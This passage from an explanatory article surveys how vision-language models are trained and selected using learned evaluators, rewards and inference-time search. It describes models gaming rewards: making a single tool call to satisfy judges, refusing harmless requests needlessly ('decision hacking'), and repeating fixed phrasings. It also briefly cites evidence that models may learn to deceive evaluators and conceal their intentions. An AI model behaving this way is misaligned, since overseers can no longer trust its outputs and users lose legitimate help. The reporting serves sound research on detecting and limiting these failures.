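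One of them is GRPO, which compares a group of answers to the same question. Each answer gets an advantage, which *MIRL* (2026) defines as:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose four answers describe the toy train, and only the first has the right number of cars. The evaluator scores them 0.6, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, so the average is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.32.

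| Answer | Evaluator's score | Advantage | Advantage if a program checks the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cars (correct) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Six cars, with vivid details | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Five cars | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Three cars | 0.1 | −1.1 | −0.6 |

When the evaluator supplies the reward, training reinforces the second answer, which is wrong, three times as strongly as the correct one. The evaluator still ranks the correct answer above two of the three wrong ones, which makes it about as accurate as GPT-4o was on VL-RewardBench.

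A single mistake by the evaluator does little harm if it makes different mistakes on other questions, because the errors push the generator in different directions. Consistent errors are more dangerous. Zou and colleagues found that evaluators favour answers with extra details, even invented ones. If an evaluator does this on thousands of questions, the generator learns to embellish its answers.

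Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn a trivial difference into a strong signal. If the scores are 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, the first answer gets an advantage of 1.4. The method in *Kimi K2.5* subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that answer would get only 0.01.

Even so, rewards from a learned evaluator can improve a model. Yang and colleagues' joint scoring, used as the reward in GRPO, improved Molmo2-4B on open-ended benchmarks, although models also judged the answers on those benchmarks.

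### Tasks with and without checkable answers

*HopChain* (2026) assigns a reward of 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones. A verifiable reward like this avoids errors in an evaluator's subjective judgments. It is easy to compute and hard to earn with a wrong answer that merely sounds good. But someone has to supply questions that have known answers and can't be answered without the image.

The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a ByteDance model, shows how much preparation the training problems need. The developers collected over a million science and mathematics problems with images. They removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions so that guessing would rarely earn a reward. They also removed problems that a model could solve from the text alone, or from the text and a caption, because training on these would reward ignoring the image.

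They then had their model answer each remaining problem 16 times and discarded problems that it never solved or solved more than 75% of the time. If a model always fails or always succeeds, every answer in a group gets the same reward, so the model can't learn from comparing them. Problems the model never solves may also have an incorrect reference answer.

Developers can also create tasks whose answers they know. For a spot-the-difference game, the ByteDance team hid part of a photograph and had an image generator fill the gap. The model had to describe the change and draw a box around it. The team also made more than 20,000 visual puzzles with solutions.

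Some checks can give partial credit. For reading text in images, the Kimi Team bases the reward on edit distance, the number of character changes needed to correct the answer. If a sign says "PLATFORM 4" and the model reads "PLATFORM 6", one of ten characters is wrong, so the reward could be 0.9. A reward that required an exact match would be 0, the same as for a blank answer.

Many multimodal tasks have no automatic check for whether a response is good. Two good descriptions of a photograph may have few words in common. A web page built from a sketch can run without errors and still look bad. A question about what to cook with the food in a picture has no single right answer, and people may disagree about whether a model should refuse a request about a photograph of a knife. For these tasks, developers need people or a learned evaluator to judge the responses.

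General visual questions fall in between, because they often have a known answer that a model can word in many ways. The Chinese company StepFun uses a language model to check these answers when training its open model STEP3-VL-10B (*STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report*, 2026).

### What developers report about their rewards

ByteDance, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Alibaba all combine checks with learned evaluators. ByteDance uses both in every batch of training questions. If a question has a checkable answer, a program computes the reward. Otherwise, an evaluator compares the new answer with a reference, which is either a known good answer or the best of several answers from an earlier version of the model. The reward is then based on the probability the evaluator assigns to the new answer being better.

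This evaluator started as an ordinary vision-language model and learned to compare two answers directly. The team found it more robust than a conventional scalar reward model. It judges each pair in both orders to counter position bias. It receives only the final solution, not the reasoning before it, so the generator is free to try different ways of thinking. However, this also means the reward does not discourage reasoning that misdescribes the image.

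People supplied many of the preferences used to train the evaluator by correcting rankings that its latest version suggested. This is faster than ranking from scratch, but people may accept some of the evaluator's mistakes, which then become training data for the next version.

The Kimi Team's generative evaluators cover chat, coding, search and the creation of documents and other files. They supplement the verifiable rewards. For example, a program might check that a web page works, while an evaluator judges how it looks.

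Evaluators often apply a rubric, which is a list of criteria. *Genesis* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a judge model scores an answer on each criterion separately and a program adds up the weighted scores:

reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₘrₘ

For the toy train, a rubric might give a weight of 0.5 to counting the cars correctly, 0.3 to naming only objects that are in the picture, and 0.2 to detail. A plain answer with the right count and no invented objects earns 0.8. A detailed answer with the wrong count but no invented objects earns 0.5. Swapping the weights for count and detail would swap the two answers' scores. A rubric shows how much each criterion counts, which a single overall score does not.

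A rubric only helps if the judge can apply each criterion. In the *Multi-Crit* tests, trained evaluators such as R1-Reward often failed to pick different winners when the criteria favoured different responses. The judge in *Genesis* is a text model, so it can't see the image. One of its three criteria is whether neighbouring steps of reasoning contradict each other, and a consistent argument that a train has six cars would meet it even if the image showed four.

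### How a reward goes wrong

Reward hacking means gaining reward without doing better at the task the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) argues that every common source of reward allows it. A reward model trained on human preferences reduces many values to one number, so a confident tone or neat formatting can raise the score even when the answer is no better. An AI judge passes on its biases. A program that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound solution.

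These flaws matter more as the generator trains. An evaluator may be accurate on the kinds of answers it learned from, but the generator's answers change. As Pan and colleagues point out, the reward model increasingly has to judge answers unlike any in its training data. High accuracy on a fixed benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee a good reward.

Alibaba's developers met this problem when they trained a Qwen model to use tools, such as zooming in on part of an image. One model judged its final answer and another judged its reasoning. In early experiments, the Qwen model learned to make a single tool call whatever the task required, because one call was enough to earn a good score from both judges. The developers then added a reward for making about as many calls as the task needed.

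The Kimi Team had a similar concern about a system that divides work among several copies of a model. A reward for starting copies could lead the system to start many without dividing the work sensibly, so the team also rewarded finished subtasks. It reduced both extra rewards to zero over the course of training.

### An experiment with deliberately flawed rewards

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the problem under controlled conditions, using Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each model received an image and a request, and had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The researchers first fine-tuned the models on examples, then trained them with GRPO on 415 harmless and 234 risky requests.

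The researchers compared three rewards:

- The outcome-only reward depends mainly on whether the model refuses. For a risky request, refusing earns 3 points and answering loses 3. For a harmless request, answering earns 1.5 points and refusing loses 1.5.
- The answer-aware reward gives less weight to refusing or answering, and adds points for words that also appear in a reference answer.
- The evidence-aware reward also gives points for naming things on a list of what the image shows, and takes points away for words that are in neither the list nor the reference answer.

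The outcome-only reward favours refusal by design. If p is the probability that a request is risky, refusing earns 3p − 1.5(1 − p) on average, and answering earns the negative of that. Refusing therefore earns more on average whenever p is above one third. Under this reward, a model that can't read the image well should refuse many requests that are probably harmless.

A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged 320 test answers from each trained model. It had the correct label and a reference answer for each request. It counted an answer as hacking if, for example, the answer refused unnecessarily or ignored the question. The table shows the share of answers counted as hacking.

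| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Evidence-aware | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked the reward less, but size did not make up for a bad reward. With the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of the 32B model's answers were worse than before reinforcement learning. With the answer-aware reward, its answers improved slightly on average, though 26.4% still got worse.

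Yao and colleagues call needless refusal "decision hacking." It became more common when they added ambiguous requests to both training and testing. With the outcome-only reward, the 2B model's hacking rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1%. That reward gives 2 points for refusing an ambiguous request and only 0.5 for answering it, which encourages refusal. The researchers conclude that adding borderline cases to the training data makes decision hacking worse unless the reward handles them well.

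Evidence hacking means mentioning objects in an image to earn reward, without using them in the answer. The evidence-aware reward encourages this because it only checks for matching words. It led to more hacking than the answer-aware reward, though only by 2 to 3 percentage points. At 2B, that is about seven answers out of 320, which could be chance, but the rate was higher at all four model sizes.

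A test on questions about charts gave the opposite result. Qwen3-VL-235B judged whether the image supported each answer, and adding this judgment to the reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only if the evaluator checks it reliably. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the task changed along with the method of checking, and the same model both gave the reward and judged the result.

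Reward-form hacking occurs when a model settles on a fixed wording that earns a high reward whatever the input. One test used an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact sentence of refusal, 1 point for other answers containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else. It compared three training algorithms on models of up to 8B parameters. With GRPO, 48% to 53% of answers were hacks. With RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group, 67% to 68% were. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the share fell from 67.2% at 2B to 45.5% at 8B.

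Yao and colleagues think GRPO does better because it dilutes extreme rewards. Suppose one answer in a group of eight contains the 5-point sentence and the other seven earn −1. With RLOO, that answer's advantage is 5 − (−1) = 6. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which exaggerates trivial differences but in this case reduces the advantage to about 2.6.

The researchers built flaws into the rewards on purpose, so these hacking rates don't show how common the problem is in commercial models. All the models, including the judge, came from one family, and no people checked the verdicts. The experiment does show clearly that a rising reward can accompany worse answers. With the outcome-only reward, the 2B model's reward rose throughout training while the quality of its answers fell by about one point on a ten-point scale.

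### Correct answers that don't depend on the order of events

A verifiable reward has no learned evaluator to exploit, but it can still teach a model to neglect its visual input. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer questions about videos and rewarded it almost entirely for correct answers. Xu periodically tested the model on multiple-choice questions from a different source, both with the normal video and with the frames in random order.

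For the first 16 training steps, the model gave the same answer to both versions about 75% to 78% of the time. By about step 24, that share had risen to 91%. A second run with a different random seed gave nearly the same curve. Xu interprets the jump as the model taking a shortcut by answering from the wording of the question and general expectations.

The evidence for that is weaker than the title suggests. Shuffling changes the order of the frames but leaves each frame intact, so a model that recognizes a red car in one frame should answer "red" either way. The test therefore shows that the answers came to depend less on the order of events, which matters for a question about what happened first, but not that the model stopped using the images.

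Xu then added a penalty of strength λ whenever an answer was correct and also stayed the same after shuffling:

reward = 0.9 × correct + 0.1 × format − λ × (correct and unchanged)

| Penalty strength λ | Answers unchanged by shuffling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% |

Xu argues that most of the lost accuracy had come from the shortcut. But some of the drop may come from the model exploiting the penalty. With λ at 1, a correct answer that doesn't change earns 1 − 1 = 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. The model can therefore earn more by getting a question wrong, even if one frame is enough to answer it.

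The timing of the penalty also seemed to matter. Xu applied it for 50 steps with λ at 1, starting from different points in the unpenalized run. The share of unchanged answers fell to 60% when the penalty started before the jump and stayed between 78% and 88% when it started well after. Xu recommends intervening early, but when the penalty applied from the first step, the share still climbed to about 89% before it fell. With one model and so few runs, the best time to intervene remains uncertain.

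### Learning what the grader wants

A model might also learn to seek its evaluator's approval in general, as well as exploiting the evaluator's particular flaws. Wang and colleagues warn that a model may come to treat its evaluator as separate from the task, and that this habit can carry over to other tasks. They cite evidence that the habit can lead models to deceive by concealing their intentions, and that such behaviour can survive later safety training.

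A tendency to search for flaws in the evaluator would be harder to correct than a preference for long answers, because fixing one flaw would only lead the model to search for another.

### Limiting the damage

One common defence is to penalize the generator for moving too far from its starting point. Training then maximizes:

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities for its answers have changed. The ByteDance team sets β to 0.00001 for questions that the learned evaluator scores, to limit reward hacking, and to 0 for questions with a checkable answer, so that the model can explore more freely. Yao and colleagues used a β of 0.04 and still found a lot of hacking. The two teams' values aren't directly comparable because their rewards have different scales, but a penalty on distance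 evidently can't correct for a reward that favors the wrong answers.

Other defences target particular hacks. StepFun's developers set the reward to zero if an answer contains an invented reference or link, and they penalize unjustified certainty. A zero is safer than a small deduction, which points earned elsewhere could offset. The Kimi Team uses several rubrics so that the generator can't adapt to the quirks of a single one.

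Developers also need to check the results with something other than the reward. Yao and colleagues recommend measuring how many hacks there are among the answers that score higher than the original model's answers to the same questions. In several of their experiments, hacking was more common in this group than among all answers, which suggests that the reward favoured hacks. A developer with little money for human graders could have them start with these higher-scoring answers.

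## Evaluators as guides for search at inference time

In the third use that Xiong and colleagues proposed, the generator answers the same question several times, and the evaluator picks the answer that the user receives. Unlike in reinforcement learning, the evaluator's verdicts don't change the generator, so a wrong verdict spoils one answer instead of training the generator to repeat the mistake. But each question takes more compute, because the generator also has to produce the answers that are rejected.

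### Ways to choose an answer

The simplest method is best-of-n. The generator writes n answers, with enough randomness that they differ, and the evaluator scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score.

An evaluator that compares answers in pairs can run a knockout tournament instead. Eight answers form four pairs, the four winners form two pairs, and the two remaining answers form the last pair. Each comparison eliminates one answer, so n answers take n − 1 comparisons, far fewer than comparing every pair in both orders. However, a single wrong judgment can eliminate the best answer.

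Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no evaluator. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt and returns the most common one. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026) points out that the generator uses the image when it writes each attempt, but the vote only counts answers and doesn't use the image. Voting works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but it can't choose among descriptions of a photograph, because no two will match. *Investigating Inference-time Scaling for Chain of Multi-modal Thought* (2025) says best-of-n could be more efficient than voting if a strong evaluator is available.

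Step-by-step search uses a process reward model, an evaluator that scores each step of a solution as well as the final answer. The generator writes several versions of the first step, the evaluator selects the one it scores highest, and the generator continues from there. Writing four versions of each step in a six-step solution takes about as much text as writing four complete solutions. The evaluator can catch a misread diagram before the generator builds on it. However, the simple form of this search never returns to a discarded step. If the evaluator picks a sound step 90% of the time and one bad step ruins the solution, only about 53% of six-step solutions would be sound.

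### Coverage and selection

Search can fail because none of the answers is right, or because the evaluator picks a wrong one. Coverage is the chance that at least one of the n answers is right. If each is right with probability p, independently of the others, then:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each answer is right with probability p = 0.3, a set of eight includes at least one right answer 94% of the time. Suppose the evaluator accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the user receives a random accepted answer, or a random answer if none is accepted. By the filtering formula for synthetic data, 63% of accepted answers are right, so accuracy levels off at 63% as the generator writes more answers.

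| Number of answers | At least one is right | The selected one is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% |
| 4 | 76% | 55% |
| 8 | 94% | 62% |
| 16 | over 99% | 63% |

After eight answers, a developer would gain almost nothing from more attempts and a lot from a better evaluator.

Real coverage usually grows more slowly than in the table, because questions differ in difficulty. A model that always gets the same 30% of questions right and always fails the rest also has an average accuracy of 30%, but its coverage stays at 30% even after a thousand attempts. *Diversity Matters* (2026) tested seven vision-language models on six benchmarks and found that voting among one model's answers brought only modest gains. It attributed this to the answers being too similar, and found that mixing models helped more.

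The 63% limit applies to picking one accepted answer. A vote among all the accepted answers can do better. Suppose 30% of attempts correctly count four cars on a toy train and 40% count six. With many attempts, a plain vote picks six. If the evaluator accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, accepted answers of four make up 24% of all attempts and accepted answers of six make up 8%, so the vote picks four. This only works if the evaluator's mistakes are random. If it makes the same miscount as the generator and accepts every answer of six, six wins by 40% to 24%.

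### From five candidates to 128

Xiong and colleagues tested best-of-n on a small scale. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, after three rounds of DPO, wrote five answers to each question, and LLaVA-Critic-7B chose one. They report that this raised the score from 100.3 to 102.0 on LLaVA-in-the-Wild and from 71.6 to 74.8 on LLaVA-Wilder, another test of open-ended conversation. These gains of 1.7 and 3.2 points were in addition to the 9.6 and 3.8 points from DPO.

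As with the DPO results, the gains may arise partly because LLaVA-Critic favors the same kinds of responses as the GPT models that grade both benchmarks. The test also doesn't compare LLaVA-Critic with an untrained evaluator.

The test of LLaVA-Critic-R1 avoids the first problem by using questions with known answers. Wang and colleagues had the model write 128 answers to each question and then pick one through a knockout tournament of seven rounds and 127 comparisons, with ties decided at random. The oracle score in the table measures coverage, counting a question as solved if any of the 128 answers is right.

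| How the answer was chosen | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision | MMMU | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no search | 74.0 | 49.7 | 30.6 | 55.2 | 65.1 |
| Majority vote | 76.4 | 54.7 | 32.9 | 60.0 | 67.4 |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B as judge | 77.1 | 55.2 | 34.7 | 61.9 | 67.9 |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 as its own judge | 78.9 | 60.9 | 44.1 | 66.4 | 69.7 |
| Oracle | 94.8 | 87.5 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 93.6 |

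Self-selection raised the average by 9.1 points, from 54.9 to 64.0, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 16.5%. Its headline figure of 13.8% is the average of that and an 11.1% relative gain for a second model, LLaVA-Critic-R1+. With the untrained judge, the gain was 4.4 points, so training the judge roughly doubled the benefit of search.

The second model, LLaVA-Critic-R1+, also shows how much selection matters. It did better than the first model when answering only once, with an average of 57.2, but it was a weaker judge. After search it averaged 63.5, slightly below the first model.

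The oracle scores make the remaining gap look larger than it is. On a question with four options, at least one of eight random guesses is right 90% of the time, and at least one of 128 almost always is. So some of the correct multiple-choice answers that the judge passed over were probably lucky guesses with bad reasoning, which a careful evaluator might well reject.

Even so, the judge was far from good on MathVision. If a judge picks the right answer from a right-wrong pair with probability q, and its errors are independent, one knockout round changes the share of right answers from p to:

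p + p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

With q = 0.6, seven rounds would raise 30.6% to about 64%. The actual result of 44.1% corresponds to a q of about 0.54, barely better than chance. The true q is probably somewhat higher, because the formula treats all questions as equally hard. Repeated errors could also explain the result, since a judge that favours one kind of wrong answer will favour it in every round.

### When a vote is enough

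Voting can also be more accurate than self-selection, as it usually was in Wu and colleagues' geometry test with four answers per question. With eight answers, voting was more accurate for all five models trained with reinforcement learning, on both geometry and MathVista. The additional answers lowered VLAA-Thinker-3B's self-selection accuracy on geometry from 27.5% to 23.5%.

The image contributed little to these choices. Wu and colleagues repeated the selection without it, giving 20 comparisons across the models, benchmarks and numbers of candidates. Accuracy was higher without the image in ten comparisons, lower in nine and the same in one.

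Different training probably explains much of the conflict with the LLaVA-Critic-R1 result. Wu and colleagues' models had learned to solve problems, not to judge answers. Wang and colleagues found that some reasoning models, including one of these, VL-Rethinker-7B, were worse judges than the model they started from.

A trained evaluator is most useful where the most common answer is wrong. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) separates cases where the majority was right from cases where it was wrong, in text-only tasks. When the majority was right, voting was nearly perfect and the evaluator added nothing. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the evaluator reduced the overall rate of selection errors from 24.7% to 3.1%, but it made little difference on school mathematics problems.

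Developers don't have to choose between the two methods. Usman, Ayub and colleagues (2026), in *VisConf*, weight each vote by the quality of the attempt behind it. They use no separate evaluator. Their score multiplies the generator's confidence in its words by the share of its attention that goes to the image. They then rank the n attempts by score and give each vote a weight:

weight = (n − rank) / (n − 1)

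Suppose five attempts to count the toy train's cars, ranked from best to worst, give the answers four, four, six, six and six. Six wins a plain vote by three to two. If the votes are weighted by rank, at 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, four wins by 1.75 to 0.75.

Across three small models and three benchmarks, a single attempt was right 50.8% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring attempt raised this to 53.8%, a plain vote to 55.4%, and a vote weighted by score to 56.4%. The weighted vote beat choosing the highest-scoring attempt in all 27 combinations of model, benchmark and number of attempts. It is only one percentage point better than a plain vote, but it takes almost no extra work. For questions with short answers, the evidence favours using quality scores to weight votes over using them alone to choose an answer.

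### Scoring each step

A process reward model needs a label for every step, which would be expensive to collect from people. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPRM*, found a way to produce the labels automatically:

1. A model writes four solutions to each question with a known answer. A program splits each into at most 12 steps.
2. From the end of each step, the model completes the solution 16 times.
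3. The step's value is the share of those 16 completions that reach the right answer.
4. The step counts as correct if its value is above zero.

This produced labels for about 2 million steps in 400,000 solutions, and about 10% of the steps were labelled incorrect. The rule is very lenient. On a question with four options, 16 completions with random answers would include the right one 99% of the time, so even a nonsensical step would usually count as correct. But stricter thresholds made the finished evaluator slightly worse.

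The evaluator, VisualPRM, has 8 billion parameters. It predicts a plus or a minus for each step of a solution, and the probability of a plus is the step's score. The solution's score is the average of its step scores. Using the highest step score instead reduced best-of-8 accuracy from 41.1% to 35.9%, because most solutions begin with a step that scores close to 1.

The table shows average results on seven benchmarks.

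| Generator | One answer | Best of eight, chosen by VisualPRM |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V2.6-8B | 29.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.4 | 45.1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32.8 | 41.2 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 36.9 | 45.8 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 44.4 | 50.7 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 46.0 | 51.9 |

A majority vote would have achieved much of this gain. With eight answers from InternVL2.5-8B, voting raised the score by 6.0 points to 38.8, while VisualPRM raised it by 8.4 points. VisualPRM's lead grew with more candidates, and with 128 it scored 44.0 compared with 40.9 for voting. An evaluator trained on nearly the same data, but with one label per solution, scored 40.4 with 64 candidates and fell to 39.7 with 128. Without evaluator training, InternVL2.5-8B was barely better than random at choosing answers, scoring 33.2 compared with 33.0.

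More varied candidates also helped, but only up to a point. When Wang, Gao and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random the generator's output is, best-of-8 accuracy was 40.5% at temperature 0.3, 41.1% at 0.7 and 38.6% at 1.3. At low temperatures the answers are too similar, and at high ones each answer is less likely to be right.

To test the step scores directly, 13 people labelled 26,950 steps in 2,866 solutions to create a benchmark called VisualProcessBench. VisualPRM scored 62.0 on it, compared with 60.3 for GPT-4o and 50 for random guessing. Progress since then seems slow. The best score in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) is 62.23, although the two overall scores may use slightly different formulas.

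*VRPRM* (2025) tests an evaluator that reasons about the image before scoring steps. It reports that best-of-8 selection with this evaluator improved three InternVL2.5 generators by 22 to 23 points, compared with 4 to 6 for VisualPRM on the same six benchmarks. Because these gains are far larger than those in other tests, another group should reproduce them before anyone relies on them.

All these best-of-8 tests use step scores to choose among finished solutions. They don't show whether choosing at every step would do better.

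### Pictures and whole computer sessions

An evaluator can also choose among generated pictures. If a user asks for a toy train with four cars, a generator can draw eight versions and an evaluator can keep the one that fits best. Voting wouldn't work because no two pictures are the same. Kumar and colleagues' MJ1 evaluator agreed with people on 80.2% of pairs of pictures made from descriptions. If it were right that often in each of three knockout rounds, the best of eight pictures would win about 52% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. This estimate is based only on MJ1's accuracy on single pairs, and would be too optimistic if a picture won several comparisons in a row because of a misleading feature, such as a striking colour.

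For computer-use agents, the candidates are whole runs, each with dozens of actions and screenshots. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, built a selection method for an agent called Agent S3. They now call the method Behavior Judge, while *Surfer 2* (2025) describes it under its earlier name, Behavior Best-of-N. It works in three steps:

1. Agent S3 attempts the task several times, each time from the same starting state.
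2. For every action, a model receives the screenshots before and after it and writes down what changed. For clicks, it also gets a marker at the pointer's position and an enlarged view of that area.
3. A judge receives the resulting narratives of all the runs in one prompt and picks the best run.

According to figures from February 2026, Agent S3 with GPT-5 completed 62.6% of 361 OSWorld desktop tasks in a single run, and 69.9% when the judge chose among ten runs. With the ten runs split between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, it completed 72.6%, about the same as the human score of 72.36%.

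Both the narratives and the direct comparison helped. Selecting among ten runs by the smaller GPT-5 Mini reached 60.2% with narratives and 56.0% with screenshots alone. An adapted WebJudge, which scored each run separately, reached 50.4%, barely above the 49.8% for a single run.

The next table separates coverage from selection when the judge chooses among four runs.

| Models that made the four runs | At least one run succeeded | The selected run succeeded |
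|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 68.2% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5 | 74.7% | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.1% | 71.6% |
| All of these and Gemini 3 | 80.5% | 68.4% |

Using all four models gave the highest coverage but a lower success rate than using only GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A weaker model sometimes solves a task that the others fail, but it also gives the judge more failed runs to reject.

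The judge's own accuracy is less certain. In the 159 tasks where the ten GPT-5 runs included both successes and failures, the judge picked a success 78.4% of the time, according to the benchmark's checking programs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then reviewed by hand the picks marked as failures and raised the figure to 92.8%, because many of these runs had completed the task in a way the programs didn't recognize. They didn't check the picks marked as successes, and doing so might have lowered the figure.

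Some of the real errors were visual. In one run, the model that wrote the narrative missed the minus sign in "−17.0". Others resemble the preference for extra detail that Zou and colleagues found. For example, one task was to hide the spreadsheet rows that contained "N/A". In one run, the agent did this with a short program and stopped. In another, it failed to notice that its program had worked and tried to do the task by hand. The judge chose the second run, which had the longer and more impressive narrative.

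Agents also provide some evidence about step-by-step search. GTA1, an agent that proposes several actions at each step and has a judge pick one, scored 63.4% with GPT-5. Choosing among ten whole runs scored higher, at 69.9%, but the underlying agents differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue that choosing each action separately commits an agent to its current plan, even if another route would be easier.

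### Search or a stronger generator

A developer with enough compute to generate several answers per question could often generate one answer from a better model instead. The InternVL2.5 results allow a rough comparison, because the compute needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to a model's number of parameters. Eight answers from the 8B model take about 2.5 times as much compute as one from the 26B model, not counting the evaluator, and score 41.2 compared with 36.9. That may be a reasonable trade. But 128 answers from the 8B model take about 27 times as much compute as one from the 38B model and score slightly worse, at 44.0 compared with 44.4.

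Search therefore makes the most sense with a small number of candidates, or when no better generator is available. It added 5.9 points even to the 78B model, the largest in the comparison. Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026), in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, compared nine ways of using more computation to answer a question. They found that small models that already perform well gain the most, up to about 30%, and often match or beat large ones, but that models lose focus when they get more computation than a question needs.

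One GPT-5 agent run has a published cost of about $0.72 per task, so ten cost $7.20. Narratives and judging add between $0.14 and $1.13, depending on whether the published cost of the narratives covers all ten runs or only one. Search completes 7.3 more tasks per hundred than a single run, so each additional success costs roughly $90 to $105. This could be worthwhile for a task that would otherwise take a professional several hours, but probably not for changing a setting in a spreadsheet.

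Using a cheaper generator doesn't necessarily save money either. Selecting among ten GPT-5 Mini runs completed 60.2% of tasks, compared with 62.6% for a single GPT-5 run. Search with the smaller model is worthwhile only if the ten runs and the judging cost less than one run of the larger model, and the user can accept a slightly lower success rate.

A smaller open Qwen model completed 33.3% of the tasks on average. This rose to 40.9% when the model also wrote the narratives and judged ten of its own runs, and to 51.5% when GPT-5 did the writing and judging instead. The stronger evaluator more than doubled the gain, but GPT-5 would have completed more tasks by doing them itself.

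When the total step budget was small, one long run did better than several short ones, which ran out of steps before finishing. Searching over whole runs also requires a separate copy of the computer for each attempt. Ten agents working in one person's email account or shopping cart would interfere with each other, and any orders placed in the nine rejected runs would still stand.

### Keeping what the search found

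Search at inference time takes extra compute for every question. Developers can make some of the benefit permanent by training the generator on the selected answers. The DPO experiments with LLaVA-Critic did this, using the best and worst of five answers to each question. The later best-of-5 test showed that search could still improve a model after three rounds of such training.

When the selected answers are used for training, they carry the evaluator's mistakes with them. In the example with eight candidates, though, 62% of the selected answers are right, which would be enough for training to help in the simple case that Feng and colleagues analysed. The main danger is still that the evaluator makes consistent mistakes, as it is when an evaluator supplies the reward.

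Training on selected answers can also make later searches less productive, because it can reduce coverage while raising accuracy, as it did in Song and colleagues' self-improvement experiments. A developer who plans to keep using search should therefore measure both coverage and accuracy after each round of training.

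## Does learning to evaluate improve a model's own answers?

LLaVA-Critic-R1 chose among 128 of its own answers, so a developer doesn't need to build a separate evaluator. Using one model for both tasks would be even more useful if learning to judge also improved its answers. Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA-Critic-R1 only to judge, then tested how well it could answer.

### Training on verdicts alone

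They started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and about 40,000 of LLaVA-Critic's preference pairs. They removed GPT's written reasons and grading criteria, because they wanted the model to find its own way of judging. Each example then contained only an image, a question, two answers and a label for the better answer or a tie. The model reasoned before each verdict, and GRPO trained it with this reward:

reward = 0.9 × correct preference + 0.1 × correct format

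A correct verdict in the right format earns 1 point, and a wrong one earns 0.1. The model never earns anything for answering a question itself.

Its average over 24 benchmarks still rose by 3.1 points, from 54.28 to 57.38. The paper's reported gain of 5.7% is the relative increase. Two of the 24 benchmarks test judging, where the model improved most, as expected. On the other 22, the gain is 2.7 points, from 53.7 to 56.4, if the base model is also instructed to reason first.

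That is a lot for a model that never practised answering. ThinkLite-VL-7B, which was trained from the same base model by a different method, averages 56.7 on those 22 benchmarks. It had practised on 70,000 questions with known answers, including mathematics and charts, while LLaVA-Critic-R1 had only compared answers about everyday images.

The effect was smaller for other base models. By the same calculation, judging practice added about 0.9 and 1.1 points to the answering scores of two versions of MiMo-VL, a stronger open model. It added 1.2 points to the score of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision.

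### Better perception or better reasoning habits

Wang and colleagues propose two explanations. To find the better answer, the model has to check both answers against the image, which could train its perception. The format reward also teaches it to reason before answering. To separate the two effects, they tested the base model with an instruction to reason first, and trained another copy with a reward only for format.

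| Benchmarks | Base model, answering directly | Base model, reasoning first | Trained on format only | LLaVA-Critic-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General visual questions | 58.6 | 57.4 | 57.4 | 60.7 |
| Reasoning about images | 42.1 | 43.2 | 43.9 | 45.8 |
| Charts | 73.3 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 74.5 |
| Reasoning about video | 46.3 | 49.3 | 49.5 | 53.2 |
| Judging | 61.3 | 62.0 | 62.6 | 68.1 |
| Overall | 54.28 | 54.37 | 54.72 | 57.38 |

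Reasoning before answering, with training on that format, accounts for about half of the gain on the two kinds of reasoning benchmark. On general visual questions and charts, scores fell slightly with this format, so something else must explain why learning to evaluate improves those scores. Better perception is a plausible explanation.

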